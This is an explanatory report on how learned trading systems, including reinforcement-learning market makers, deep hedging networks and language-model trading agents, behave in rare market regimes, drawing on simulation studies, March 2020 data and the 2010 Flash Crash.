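# Can learned trading systems be trusted in rare market conditions? Commodities, derivatives and safeguards

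## What learned trading systems are and the markets they trade in

A learned trading system is a computer program that uses a model trained on data to decide what to buy and sell. The model may be a statistical forecaster, a policy learned by trial and error in a simulated market, or a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. Older, rule-based algorithms follow instructions that a person wrote, so anyone with the code can work out what the program will do if oil falls by a fifth in a day. A learned system has no such instructions to read, so its owners have to test it. Nearly all the market history they can use comes from ordinary days, but the worst losses come on unusual ones. Testing is harder still for commodities such as oil, gas, metals and grain, because full storage tanks or a late cargo can move their prices as much as trading does.

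### Orders, futures and margin

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are willing to trade. A limit order specifies a price and stays in the book, while a market order trades immediately against the best prices there. Suppose the book for crude oil futures holds bids for 20 contracts at $69.99 a barrel, 30 at $69.98 and 50 at $69.95. A market order to sell 60 contracts uses up the first two bids and part of the third. The best remaining bid is four cents lower than before, and this drop is the order's price impact. When traders are nervous, the book might hold bids for only 5 contracts at $69.99, 5 at $69.90 and 80 at $69.50, and the same order would lower the best bid by 49 cents.

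Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, who offer to buy and to sell at all times and earn the gap between the two prices. If the highest offer to buy is $69.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $70.01, the gap is two cents a barrel. A market maker who buys just before a sharp fall loses far more than that. Market makers therefore tend to quote smaller amounts or wider gaps when prices jump, which makes liquidity scarcest when the most people want to sell.

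A futures contract binds two parties to trade a set amount of something at a set price on a later date. The main US oil contract, for West Texas Intermediate (WTI) crude, covers 1,000 barrels for delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. The broker MetroTrade explains that a move of $1 a barrel is therefore worth $1,000 per contract. Producers, refiners and airlines use the contract to protect themselves against price changes, and speculators use it to bet on those changes. Most traders close their positions before delivery, but the possibility of delivery ties the futures price to the price of physical oil and the cost of storing it.

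Futures traders post collateral, called the initial margin, through a broker instead of paying a contract's full value up front. The exchange's clearinghouse holds this collateral. Brokers may require more than the exchange does, as TD Ameritrade warned its clients. CME Group runs the exchange that lists WTI. Under the rules in its *Performance Bonds/Margins*, a trader whose account falls below a lower threshold, the maintenance margin, gets a margin call for enough money to bring the account back to the initial level.

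An undated table from the broker Webull lists an initial margin of $12,263.90 for one WTI contract and a maintenance margin of $11,149. A trader who buys one contract at $70 therefore controls $70,000 worth of oil with about $12,264. If oil falls to $69, the account loses $1,000 and holds $11,263.90, which is still above the maintenance margin. At $68 it holds $10,263.90, and the broker demands $2,000 to restore the initial margin. The trader has lost 16% of the collateral after a fall of less than 3% in the oil price. If the trader cannot find the cash, the broker sells the contract, which adds another sell order to a falling market. A fall of a little over $12 from the purchase price would wipe out the deposit, and the trader would owe any further losses.

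An option gives its buyer, for a fee, the right but not the obligation to buy (a call) or sell (a put) at a fixed price. The trader above might pay $1,500 for a put with a fixed price of $68. If oil drops to $60, the futures contract loses $10,000 but the put is worth at least $8,000. The put's seller bears the loss on the put and usually limits it by delta hedging, which means selling some futures at the start and more as oil falls, because the put's value then moves more nearly one for one with the oil price.

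### Four kinds of automated trader

A rule-based algorithm applies fixed rules and optimises nothing while it runs. A trend-following fund, for example, might buy oil futures whenever the average price of the last 50 days is above the average of the last 200, and sell when it drops below. Somebody chose those numbers beforehand, perhaps after trying many others on past prices. Most of the automated commodity trading on record is rule-based. A trend follower may trade once a day, whereas a rule-based market maker can change its quotes within millionths of a second.

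Supervised forecasting models learn from past examples with known answers. Each example pairs the data available to the model at one moment, x, with the price change that followed, y. Training adjusts the model f to make the average squared error over all N examples, (1/N) Σ (y − f(x))², as small as possible. The model produces only a forecast, so a separate step has to turn it into an order. The Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body in which trading firms and their clients draw up standards of conduct, gives an example in *AI in Trading* (2026). An execution algorithm tries to match the day's volume-weighted average price. Learned models predict prices and volumes, and ordinary rules split the order and schedule the pieces. Small forecasting models can produce a forecast in microseconds, though it may be for a time seconds or months ahead.

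Reinforcement learning removes the separate step between forecast and order. The trained program, called a policy, takes in the state of the market and its own position and outputs an action, such as selling five contracts now. Each action earns a numerical reward, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. For a market maker, the reward might be trading profit minus a penalty for holding too many contracts. An action's effects matter in training only if they change the reward. If the designers reward only the policy's own profit, a trade that pushes the price down for everyone else doesn't lower the reward unless the fall also hurts the policy's own position. A small policy can act within milliseconds, although one that sells a large order over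 an afternoon may only need to decide every few seconds.

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it look up prices, read the news and place orders. The model is trained first to predict text, and then to produce answers and actions that human or automatic graders score highly. The goal of making a trading profit usually comes only from the user's instructions. Each decision takes seconds or minutes, which is far too slow for quoting prices on a fast exchange.

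One firm may use several of these systems together. FMSB gives the illustrative example of a currency dealer that uses language models to turn news and analysts' reports into a measure of sentiment. Because this takes time, the measure affects orders only through several later steps. Forecasting models combine it with market data, and reinforcement learning then adjusts client prices and the timing of trades. The dealer checks every order against fixed limits on price, size and position before sending it. Whether "an AI" is trading depends on which layer is meant, and a failure in one layer may or may not be stopped by the next.

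### What firms and their customers use now

In wholesale markets, learned models mostly supply inputs. Practitioners most often told FMSB that they use them to produce forecasts or liquidity estimates for a larger, conventional system. Some firms also let learned models choose trading venues or split orders. FMSB found no market-facing system running with full autonomy, and it understood that generative AI was not used in direct trading. These findings rest on firms' descriptions of themselves, without counts, and a firm with a profitable autonomous system would have little reason to describe it to competitors. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a Bank of England official, told a central bankers' forum in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, "but that could change quickly". Her source for current use was the FMSB review, so her account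 is not separate evidence of it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025), 99% of leading financial firms in derivatives markets reported in 2023 that they had deployed AI "in some capacity", a category that would include a fraud filter. Most firms with predictive models used them for risk management, fraud detection, operations and compliance. In a separate 2024 survey of financial firms, 89% already used generative AI, mainly for internal work. Neither figure measures the share of trading decisions made by learned models.

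The evidence for commodities is even thinner. *'AI is a huge accelerator' as energy traders scale execution* (Jakubowski, 2026), a report from an industry panel, says energy trading firms are increasingly using AI to improve execution, find liquidity and automate their processes, but gives no figures for the increase. The panel's speakers still called human oversight critical.

Some retail brokers now let customers trade through language-model agents. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to special accounts. The agents could trade stocks at first, with options, crypto and futures to follow, according to EMARKETER's *Robinhood customers can soon let AI agents make trades for them*. More than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app. The built-in agents are meant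 for people with no technical knowledge. Users pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put Robinhood's customer base at roughly 29 million. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

In the same announcement, Robinhood wrote that agents "use Robinhood's tools" almost 30 million times a day, but Roberts described this as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. A tool call may be only a request for a price, not a trade. Thirty million trades a day would be about 200 for each of the 150,000 accounts.

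Robinhood's agentic accounts hold small sums so far. On the company's results call of 27 October, published in Chinese translation as 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), its chief executive said that they held more than $250 million. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the nearly $400 billion that customers hold on the platform. It averages about $1,700 an account if the number of accounts had stayed at 150,000. Each agent can reach only the money in its own account, and by default the customer must approve every trade. An agent that waits for approval is closer to an adviser than an autonomous trader, so the number of accounts with approval switched off would measure autonomy better than the number opened. Even so, FMSB's finding that generative AI is not used for direct trading describes wholesale firms in February 2026, and it no longer fits markets as a whole.

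### Four tests of sensible behaviour

Whether anyone can trust such a system depends on what they want from it. A learned trading system behaves sensibly, in the sense used from here on, if it passes four tests:

1. Its losses stay within a set bound.
2. It does not deepen a market fall.
3. It stays within the law.
4. It stops when told to.

European law on algorithmic trading contains something close to the last three. The *General Organisational Requirements* for trading firms require testing to ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, obeys the trading venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off when necessary. A later article of the same law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires firms to be able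 to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

The loss bound is the easiest to measure, for instance as the largest drop in the account from its previous peak. It is harder to guarantee, because the price can jump past the level at which the system would have sold. The second test compares what the price did with what it would have done without the system, which researchers have to estimate, usually by simulation, because nobody can observe it in a live market. A market maker, for example, can fail this test without selling anything, by withdrawing its bids and leaving fewer buy orders for the next seller.

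These two tests can conflict, because a system that protects its owner as designed can still harm others. The trader with one oil contract could limit losses by selling at $68, with a negligible effect on the market. Selling ten thousand contracts for the same reason would push the price down further.

The legal test covers conduct such as spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one plans to cancel. US law on manipulation tends to require proof of intent, which the Congressional Research Service notes is awkward to apply to an algorithm. The test here therefore looks at the orders a system sends and their effects. Stopping a system by cancelling its orders does not close its positions. The oil trader still faces margin calls after the program is off, and an option seller whose hedging program stops is left exposed to the next price move.

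### Why rare regimes matter

A market regime is a period in which volatility, liquidity and the links between prices keep roughly the same pattern. Crisis regimes are rare and short. Ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500 trading days, of which perhaps 25 belong to a crisis. If the training objective is the average error, it equals 0.99 times the error on ordinary days plus 0.01 times the error on crisis days. If the two errors start out equal, a model that cuts its error on ordinary days by 2% scores better than one that eliminates its error on crisis days.

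Squared errors already give extra weight to large price moves, and a designer can also give crisis days more weight. These remedies are only partial, because the 25 crisis days probably come from one or two episodes, and a model that fits them closely may learn the particulars of those episodes and little about the next one. Finer data does not help much either, because a million order-book records can all come from the same crash.

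The losses are lopsided in the other direction. A system that sells the $68 put from the earlier example every month for $1,500 makes money in every month that ends with oil above $68. If oil ends one month at $50, the system loses $16,500 after the premium, or eleven months' income. A reinforcement learning policy trained only on the quiet months, with profit as its reward, would learn to sell as many puts as its limits allow, and its record would look best just before the oil price fell. Some rare regimes also end within minutes, as in the US Flash Crash of 2010, so a human supervisor has little time to notice the change.

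Clearinghouses face a similar problem when they set margin requirements. CME Group (2024) bases margins on past prices, using windows of one month to ten years or longer, depending on the product. It also allows for event risk that the historical data may not reflect.

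## How one learned trader behaves when the market changes

A model trained on past data can fail when new data look different, a change researchers call distribution shift. In trading, this may mean higher volatility, a long run of orders on one side of the market, or fewer bids from other traders. Market making is a good test case because the task is easy to state and a learned policy can be compared with a standard formula.

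### A formula with the wrong volatility

Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published that formula in 2008. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, describe it as two steps. The market maker first calculates a reservation price, which is a valuation of the asset that allows for the inventory already held. The market maker then places a bid below this price and an offer above it, at distances that depend on how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the market. The reservation price is

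r = s − q g v (T − t)

Here s is the mid price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer, and q is the inventory, which is negative for a trader who has sold more than they own. The market maker's risk aversion is g, v is the variance of the price, and T − t is the time left until the close. A market maker who holds a lot of the asset values it below the mid price and lowers both quotes, which makes a sale more likely and another purchase less likely.

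Suppose a market maker in oil futures holds 20 contracts with half a trading day left. Oil is at $70, its daily standard deviation is $1 (so v = 1), and g is 0.001. The reservation price is 70 − 20 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 = $69.99. The market maker quotes 3 cents to either side, bidding $69.96 and offering at $70.02.

Now volatility doubles to $2 a day. The variance quadruples, so the reservation price should drop to $69.96 and the quotes to $69.93 and $69.99. A program that still uses the old variance quotes 3 cents too high on both sides. If the rate of trades falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 3 cents of distance, which is roughly the decline that makes 3 cents the right distance, the program buys 2.7 times as often as it should and sells only 37% as often. It therefore tends to add to a position whose risk has doubled. Twenty contracts cover 20,000 barrels, so a one-standard-deviation move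 over the rest of the day is now worth about $28,000 instead of $14,000.

A person can correct the formula by entering a new variance, but a learned policy usually has no such setting. Its response to risk is spread over thousands of network weights, and if volatility never changed during training, those weights encode no response to a change.

### How a learned market maker works

In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) trained a reinforcement learning market maker in a simulated order book. The simulator generates random orders of one unit each, and none of the other traders reacts strategically to the market maker.

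The policy receives a state made up of the gap between the best bid and offer, the number of orders waiting at and next to the best prices, and its own inventory. An action is one of six ways to place a bid and an offer. For instance, the policy can join both best prices, or improve the bid by one tick (the smallest allowed price step) and leave the offer at the best price. It has at most one order on each side. Its inventory can't go beyond 8 units in either direction, because the program stops bidding at +8 and stops offering at −8.

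After every event in the order book, the policy earns

reward = d (m − p) − f q² − f max(|q| − 4, 0)²

where d is +1 for a purchase, −1 for a sale and 0 if the policy did not trade, p is the price of the trade, m is the mid price just after it, and f sets the strength of the inventory penalty. In the main experiment f was 0.001. Buying one tick below the mid price earns 1. Holding 2 units costs 0.004 per event, but holding 8 costs 0.08, so 13 events at the limit wipe out the profit from that purchase.

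This reward leaves out how later price moves change the value of the inventory, and the penalty is a substitute for that. It is a reasonable substitute when buying and selling are balanced, because later price moves then roughly average out. The penalty has the same role as g times v in the older formula, and the designers also fix it before trading starts.

In training, the policy goes through 2,000 simulated sessions. For each action in each state, a neural network estimates the probabilities of different totals of future reward. After the policy tries an action, the training program moves the estimate towards the reward that followed plus the network's estimate for the next state. In deployment, the policy takes the action with the highest expected total. The network's weights no longer change, so the policy still responds to its inputs but does not learn from its losses.

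### When orders keep coming from one side

Moret and Lillo compared the learned policy with a later version of the Avellaneda–Stoikov formula in a steady market, using 10,000 simulated sessions per setting. At similar levels of risk, the learned policy earned more. It also tolerated more imbalance, staying profitable when purchases made up between roughly 40% and 60% of market orders. The formula began to lose money on average when that share fell below about 42% or rose above about 58%.

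The share of purchases among market orders was then varied. It jumped to a random level between 20% and 80%, stayed there for 60 market orders on average, and jumped again. The policy could not observe the share directly. If the share falls to 30%, seven in ten market orders are sales, so the policy's bid fills far more often than its offer. The policy buys until it reaches its limit of 8 units, then stays at that limit while the selling pushes the price down. When the share jumps above 50%, the same can happen in the other direction.

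The policy repeatedly reached its inventory limits. Its mean profit fell from 100% of the steady-market benchmark to −39%, and the standard deviation of its profit rose from 10% to 34%. It performed worse when regimes lasted longer.

Making the penalty on inventory five times as strong reduced the decline in profit but did not remove it. One likely reason is that the penalty depends on how much the policy holds, not on whether buyers or sellers are placing the orders. It pushes the policy to sell once it has bought, but in a wave of selling few buyers arrive to take the inventory.

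A new policy trained on changing regimes worked better. It also received an estimate of the current share of purchases, updated after every market order, and a measure of how close its orders were to the front of the queue. It rarely hit the inventory limits and earned 37% of the steady-market profit, with a standard deviation of 11%. Although it had trained only on regimes that lasted 60 market orders on average, it remained profitable when they averaged 15 or 240. When successive regimes tended to push in the same direction, its mean profit dropped by a further 16%.

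The experiment can't separate the causes of this improvement, because the steady-market policy and the regime-trained policy differed in their training data, their inputs and the weight their training gave to future rewards. A reward 100 events away counted for about 5% of its value in training the steady-market policy and about 90% in training the regime-trained one. A regime lasts around 1,800 events, so some of the benefit may come from this greater weight on future rewards alone.

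Moret and Lillo also continued training the policy, choosing sessions more often if it had done badly in them. This raised mean profit by 14% to 17% and cut the standard deviation of profit by a quarter. However, every stress test kept the share of purchases between 20% and 80%. The tests changed how long one-sided trading lasted and how often it repeated, but they never included trading more one-sided than in training, which a panic might produce.

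### Real prices from March 2020

In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained and tested market makers using real data from four US stocks. They trained them on 144 trading days of 2019, chose settings on the 48 days up to 28 February 2020, and tested the result on the 48 days from 1 March, when the pandemic hit markets. The policy made a decision every minute based on a state that included recent volatility and order flow.

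Ordinary training picks the action with the best expected result under a single estimated model of the market. Robust training looks for the action that does best under the worst model in a set:

choose a to maximise min over P of E_P[reward + αV(next state)]

Here a is the action, P is a model within a set distance of the estimated one, V is the value of the next state, and α makes later rewards count less. Designers choose the maximum distance and whether the bad scenarios concentrate on a few harmful outcomes or spread over many. The second choice changed the policy's behaviour more.

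The table gives Sharpe ratios (average profit divided by its standard deviation) for the 2020 test. "Classical" is the Avellaneda–Stoikov rule. The last two columns show robust policies that Chen and colleagues selected for the highest profit or the highest Sharpe ratio before March.

| Stock | Buy orders per minute, 2020 | Classical | Learned | Robust, chosen on profit | Robust, chosen on Sharpe ratio |
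|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 56 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 4.55 | 5.52 |
| Tesla | 34 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 2.41 | 3.95 |
| Twilio | 6 | −0.48 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| McCormick | 3 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The ratio of 5.52 for Apple is less impressive than it looks. It rose because the policy's profits varied much less, but they averaged only about half those of the ordinary learned policy. The robust policy chosen on profit had a more impressive result, since it earned 12% more than the ordinary policy and still more than doubled the ratio.

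The gains depend on liquidity because a market maker controls risk by trading. On the real data, the robust policies mainly offered smaller quantities and cut them further near the close. This costs little in Apple, where another order arrives about every second and the market maker can soon sell what it buys. In McCormick, a spice company, only about three buy orders arrive per minute, so a market maker that buys may have to hold the stock while its price moves and pay to unload the rest at the close. Offering less there reduces the few chances to earn the spread without making it much easier to sell. The same difficulty would arise in commodities, where the nearest oil contracts trade heavily and those for delivery years ahead trade much less.

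For Twilio, the robust policy chosen on profit made money in the crisis, but the one chosen on its Sharpe ratio lost more than the policy without robust training. This is another problem, because whoever sets the level of caution has to use data from before the crisis.

The ordinary learned policy's result on Apple is also odd, because it did better in the crash than in its test on 2019 data, where its Sharpe ratio was only 0.58. A likely explanation is that the test makes the chance of a quote filling depend only on its distance from the mid price. In a real crash, sellers often hit a market maker's bid just before the price drops further, a cost known as adverse selection. The study does not model this cost, so the simulated market maker earned more from heavy trading in March 2020 while facing too little of the risk. Results are sensitive to such assumptions. In a separate simulation,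 Chen and colleagues made quotes fill less often than in training, and the ordinary policy's profit was 77% lower than in the stable market. Robust training made profits steadier in that simulation but did not restore them.

Historical prices also cannot respond to the policy being tested. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) warn in *(Deep) Learning to Trade* that tests on fixed data can overstate performance, because policies that learn well alone do worse when many learn at once.

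### Training against an adversary

Another way to prepare a policy for bad markets is to train a second program, an adversary, to create them. Wang and colleagues set up a game in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the market maker's. At each step the adversary sets the average direction of the price, the rate at which market orders arrive, and how quickly the chance of a trade falls as quotes move away from the mid price. The researchers trained the adversary first and then trained the market maker against it.

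A market maker rewarded only for profit and trained without an adversary had a Sharpe ratio of 5.93. Training against an adversary raised the ratio to 16.54. Mean profit fell by 14%, from 66.8 to 57.7, but the standard deviation of profit fell by 69%.

Much simpler methods achieved most of the same gain. Drawing the three market settings at random for each session, with no adversary, gave a ratio of 14.79. Keeping the market fixed and adding a small inventory penalty gave 14.56. The original policy trained without an adversary had done badly partly because nothing in its reward discouraged it from building up inventory. All these ratios come from tests in the steady market with no adversary present. The results show that adversarial training led to steadier trading in normal conditions, which is useful, but they don't show how the policy would do in a crash.

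The adversary can vary market conditions only within the limits its designers set. Here it could change the price trend within a fixed range and the arrival of orders by up to 25% either way. It could not change volatility, make the price jump or remove every other bid from the market. Because volatility stayed constant, this training would not have prepared a policy for the doubling in the oil example. Wider limits would cover more cases, but a market maker trained against an unlimited adversary would learn that the only safe choice is not to trade.

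Wang and colleagues gave some of their market makers the option to stop quoting. These market makers almost never used it, and quoted on both sides more than 95% of the time. This is only weak evidence that they would pass the test of not deepening a market fall, because each trade in the simulation was for a single unit, so staying in the market was rarely dangerous. A market maker that faced large sell orders might learn to stop quoting.

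### Two older experiments on bubbles and crashes

Other learned traders bet on the direction of prices instead of making markets, and their training data can determine whether they calm or destabilise a market.

In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained such traders in a simulated stock market. Bubbles formed when a few rule-based traders chased rising or falling prices, and burst when the simulator stopped those traders from placing orders. The learned traders could buy, sell or do nothing once a minute, and were rewarded only for the change in their account's value. The researchers varied only the share of training sessions that contained a bubble, from none to all.

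Traders that had trained without bubbles followed short-term price trends. In one test session, such a trader kept buying as the price rose, doubled the gap between the price and the stock's underlying value, and lost heavily when the bubble burst. Traders that had trained only on bubble sessions sold as the price rose. With them in the market, bubbles were on average 20% smaller and 26% shorter than with the traders that had trained without bubbles. They earned 98.8% of their starting cash on average, compared with 44.6% for the traders that had trained without bubbles.

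The two kinds of trader had the same reward and the same inputs, so training data alone made one of them harmful to the market. Training on crises may not make profit-seeking traders stabilising in real markets, where a bubble can last longer than a trader's money. In this simulator, every bubble burst on schedule, within a day, and betting against it paid. Bubble experience also did not bring the traders' losses under control, as their profits varied about as widely as those of traders without it, with a standard deviation of more than twice the starting cash.

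Also in 2023, Villamarín Díaz and Guerrero-Mosquera tested five reinforcement learning methods on daily prices of one stock, JPMorgan Chase, in *Navigating Black Swan Events in Algorithmic Trading*. The most complex method, a deep Q-network, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.75 on its training data and −1.47 on later data. Simpler methods, which stored their estimates in a table, held up better. In the crash of March 2020, all the strategies lost money, and none of the learned ones beat a simple rule or just holding the stock.

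The reward helps explain this behavior. It was +1 for a profitable day and −1 for a losing one, whatever the amount, so training penalized a crash no more than a small loss. A policy that gained a little on nine days and lost a third of its money on the tenth would have scored +8. One stock and one crash are weak evidence about learned traders in general, but this flaw would matter in any market.

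### Learning after deployment

If training can't cover every market regime, a policy might keep learning while it trades. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) examines two ways to do this in a simulated stock market where the number of competing market makers changes without warning.

The direct way to adapt a learned trader to a changed market is to keep training its network on new data. This can erase what it learned earlier, so a policy that adapts to a month of calm may lose its responses to a crisis. Designers can freeze some layers of the network, penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or mix old data with the new. All these methods slow forgetting by making the policy change less, which also slows its response to a new regime.

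Fernández Vicente's alternative keeps several finished policies, each trained against a different number of competitors. At regular intervals, each policy trades in a short trial. The program adjusts each policy's weight according to the results and uses the weights to set how long each policy trades before the next round of trials. Older results gradually count for less.

Unlike continued training, this keeps each policy as its designers tested it. But the trials take time and use real money, and the program might still be trying out policies for calm markets during a crash that lasts minutes. It also can choose only among the policies it already has. Adding one trained in the harshest conditions may not be easy, because the market maker that Fernández Vicente trained against seven competitors struggled to learn a suitable policy at all.

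### Deep hedging

Firms that sell options have to hedge them, and here too a network can take over from a formula. Textbook delta hedging assumes that trading is free and continuous. Deep hedging drops both assumptions and lets a network learn the hedge from simulated price paths:

1. A simulator generates many possible paths for the price until the option expires.
2. At each trading time on each path, the network receives the price, the time left and the current hedge, and outputs how many futures to hold.
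3. At expiry the program calculates the result, premium − payout + Σ hₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − trading costs, where hₖ is the number of futures held at time k (negative if sold) and Sₖ is the value of one contract.
4. Training adjusts the network to improve some measure of risk over all the paths, such as the average of the worst 5% of results.

The network can learn to hedge without anyone working out the right hedge beforehand. It can learn, for example, to ignore small price moves when trading on them would cost more than it saves. But it learns what works in the simulator, so the simulator's errors carry over to the hedge.

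In one hypothetical case, a firm has sold 100 of the oil puts described earlier, with a fixed price of $68 and a premium of $1,500 each. Oil is at $70, and the network has sold 35 futures as a hedge. In the simulator, the price never moved by more than $3 overnight. One night oil drops to $60. The puts now cost the firm at least $800,000, while the futures gain $350,000 and the premiums brought in $150,000, so the firm has lost at least $300,000. Delta hedging would also have done badly, because it too holds only a partial hedge before a jump. With the network, however, the firm's measure of its risk fails together with the hedge, because the network's estimate of the worst 5% of results came from the same simulator.

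A smaller error in the simulator can do harm even without a price jump. Suppose simulated oil prices rise by 2 cents a day on average, perhaps because the firm fitted the simulator to a period of rising prices. Each futures contract the network sells then loses an average of $20 a day in the simulation, so the network can improve its score by selling too few. This is in effect a bet that oil will rise, and it loses most when oil falls, which is also when the puts pay out.

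The remedies resemble those for market makers. Designers can train the network on paths from several simulators, or on the worst paths within some distance of the main simulator, and test it on real prices it has not trained on. These steps protect only against the kinds of error that the designers anticipated.

Commodities introduce additional errors. The experiments above all used stocks or simulated assets, and none of the policies had an input for storage space or delivery dates, which strongly affect the price of oil close to delivery. The way a stock simulator calculates prices can also be wrong for oil. Chen and colleagues simulate prices through percentage changes, which is reasonable for shares because their prices cannot fall below zero. The WTI oil contract, however, traded below zero in April 2020, and a hedging network trained on oil prices simulated this way would have had no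 negative prices in its training data.

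## How many learned traders acting at once can cause a crash

A trading program can do well when its owners test it alone and still help cause a crash if hundreds of similar programs sell at the same moment. The best-known crash involving automated traders took place on 6 May 2010. The programs involved were rule-based, so the crash is only indirect evidence about learned ones, but it shows well how a market can run out of buyers within minutes.

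### The Flash Crash of 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. They released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. News about European government debt had unsettled traders all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, as CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010). One firm then used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion. Yadav (2020) identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company.

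High-frequency traders, who usually hold positions only briefly, were among the first buyers. Trading volume rose, and the selling program responded by sending more orders, according to CNNMoney's (2010) report on the official findings. This rule is sensible in a normal market, where high volume means plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders resell the same contracts to one another. For example, a program might aim to make up a tenth of all trading. If the 1,000 contracts it has just sold change hands five more times, volume rises by 5,000 and the program sells another 500, although no lasting buyer has appeared.

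FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a derivatives trade press article, gives figures for the 13 minutes from 2:32 p.m. The program sold about 35,000 contracts. All fundamental sellers together, meaning those who trade to change a lasting position, sold about 80,000 net, 13 times as many as at the same time on the previous three days. Fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, ten times the usual number but 30,000 fewer than were sold. Short-term traders therefore had to buy the rest, and many of them would soon want to sell too.

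Arbitrageurs, who buy in the cheaper of two linked markets and sell in the more expensive one, spread the shock from futures to shares. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders for SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 index, had fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level. Buyers then also became scarce in individual stocks. Where ordinary bids had disappeared, a market order to sell could be filled at a stub quote, a placeholder bid as low as a penny. CME Group (2010) later wanted to end the use of stub quotes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and US shares briefly lost $1 trillion in value.

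At 2:45:28 the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The CFTC explained at a hearing soon after the crash that the exchange's software does this when orders could set off a cascade that moves the price beyond a set amount. The pause gives other traders time to enter new orders. Buyers returned, and the E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY. CME Group credited the pause with the recovery, which fits the timing, although prices had also fallen far enough by then to attract bargain hunters. The selling program kept going until 2:51 while prices rose, so the market could evidently absorb its sales once there were enough buyers.

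Parts of this account remain in dispute. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, argued that futures had held up better than shares, because at the height of the crash the E-mini's price range within a minute was as little as a fifth of SPY's. But a similar gap could appear if the E-mini had fallen and steadied before SPY. US authorities later alleged that the trader Navinder Sarao had helped cause the crash, but Yadav cites an analysis by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin that disputes this.

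Anyone who had read the selling program's rule could have predicted how it would respond to rising volume. But nobody can tell in advance whether a thousand learned systems would respond alike, so researchers have begun to measure how similar their responses are.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In economics, investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy what most others have done. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), by two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether language models do this. It repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, using language models in place of the 32 finance professionals in London.

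Eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, or to do nothing. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and everyone can see the earlier trades. A computer sets the price at the asset's expected value given those trades.

Whether it pays to herd depends on how fast the price moves. Suppose the first two traders both buy. In one version of the game, the computer assumes that every trader has a signal. The two purchases then make a value of 100 more likely than a value of 0 by a factor of (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4, and the price rises from 50 to 84. A third trader with a bad signal should put the value at 70 and sell. In another version, the computer assumes only a 15% chance that there is any information to trade on, so the same purchases raise the price only to 58. The third trader has a signal and therefore knows that there is information, so even with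 a bad signal this trader should put the value at 69 and buy.

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They traded the same way regardless of their signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

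This independence was partly a mistake, because the models gave too little weight to earlier trades even when those trades were more informative than their own signal. Hansen and Lee then told the models when copying would maximise profit, and the models sometimes herded, though still not readily. A firm that trades for profit would probably give its models similar guidance, so the first result may understate how much they would herd in practice.

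The wording of the instructions also mattered. When red meant a good signal and green a bad one, the models seldom traded sensibly. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiment also gives each trader a separate signal, so the chance that all eight signals are wrong is 0.3⁸, or less than one in 10,000. If all eight traders relied on one news feed that was right 70% of the time, they would all be wrong 30% of the time and would trade the wrong way together without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee deliberately left out this problem and learned collusion, in which trading programs learn to coordinate for profit.

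### Investors who make each other leave

Investors can also harm one another by leaving. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a simulated mutual fund whose investors can redeem their shares early or stay until its project matures. The fund loses money when it pays out early because its assets are hard to sell, so each early redemption leaves less for those who stay. Everyone should leave if the project is very weak and stay if it is very strong. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do.

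The researchers compared language models with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest payoff − old estimate)

Here, *a* is the weight given to the latest result. Without any risk of default, the Q-learning investors coordinated well and settled on a clear rule for when to redeem. With default risk, they redeemed too often, even when the project was strong and staying invested paid more on average.

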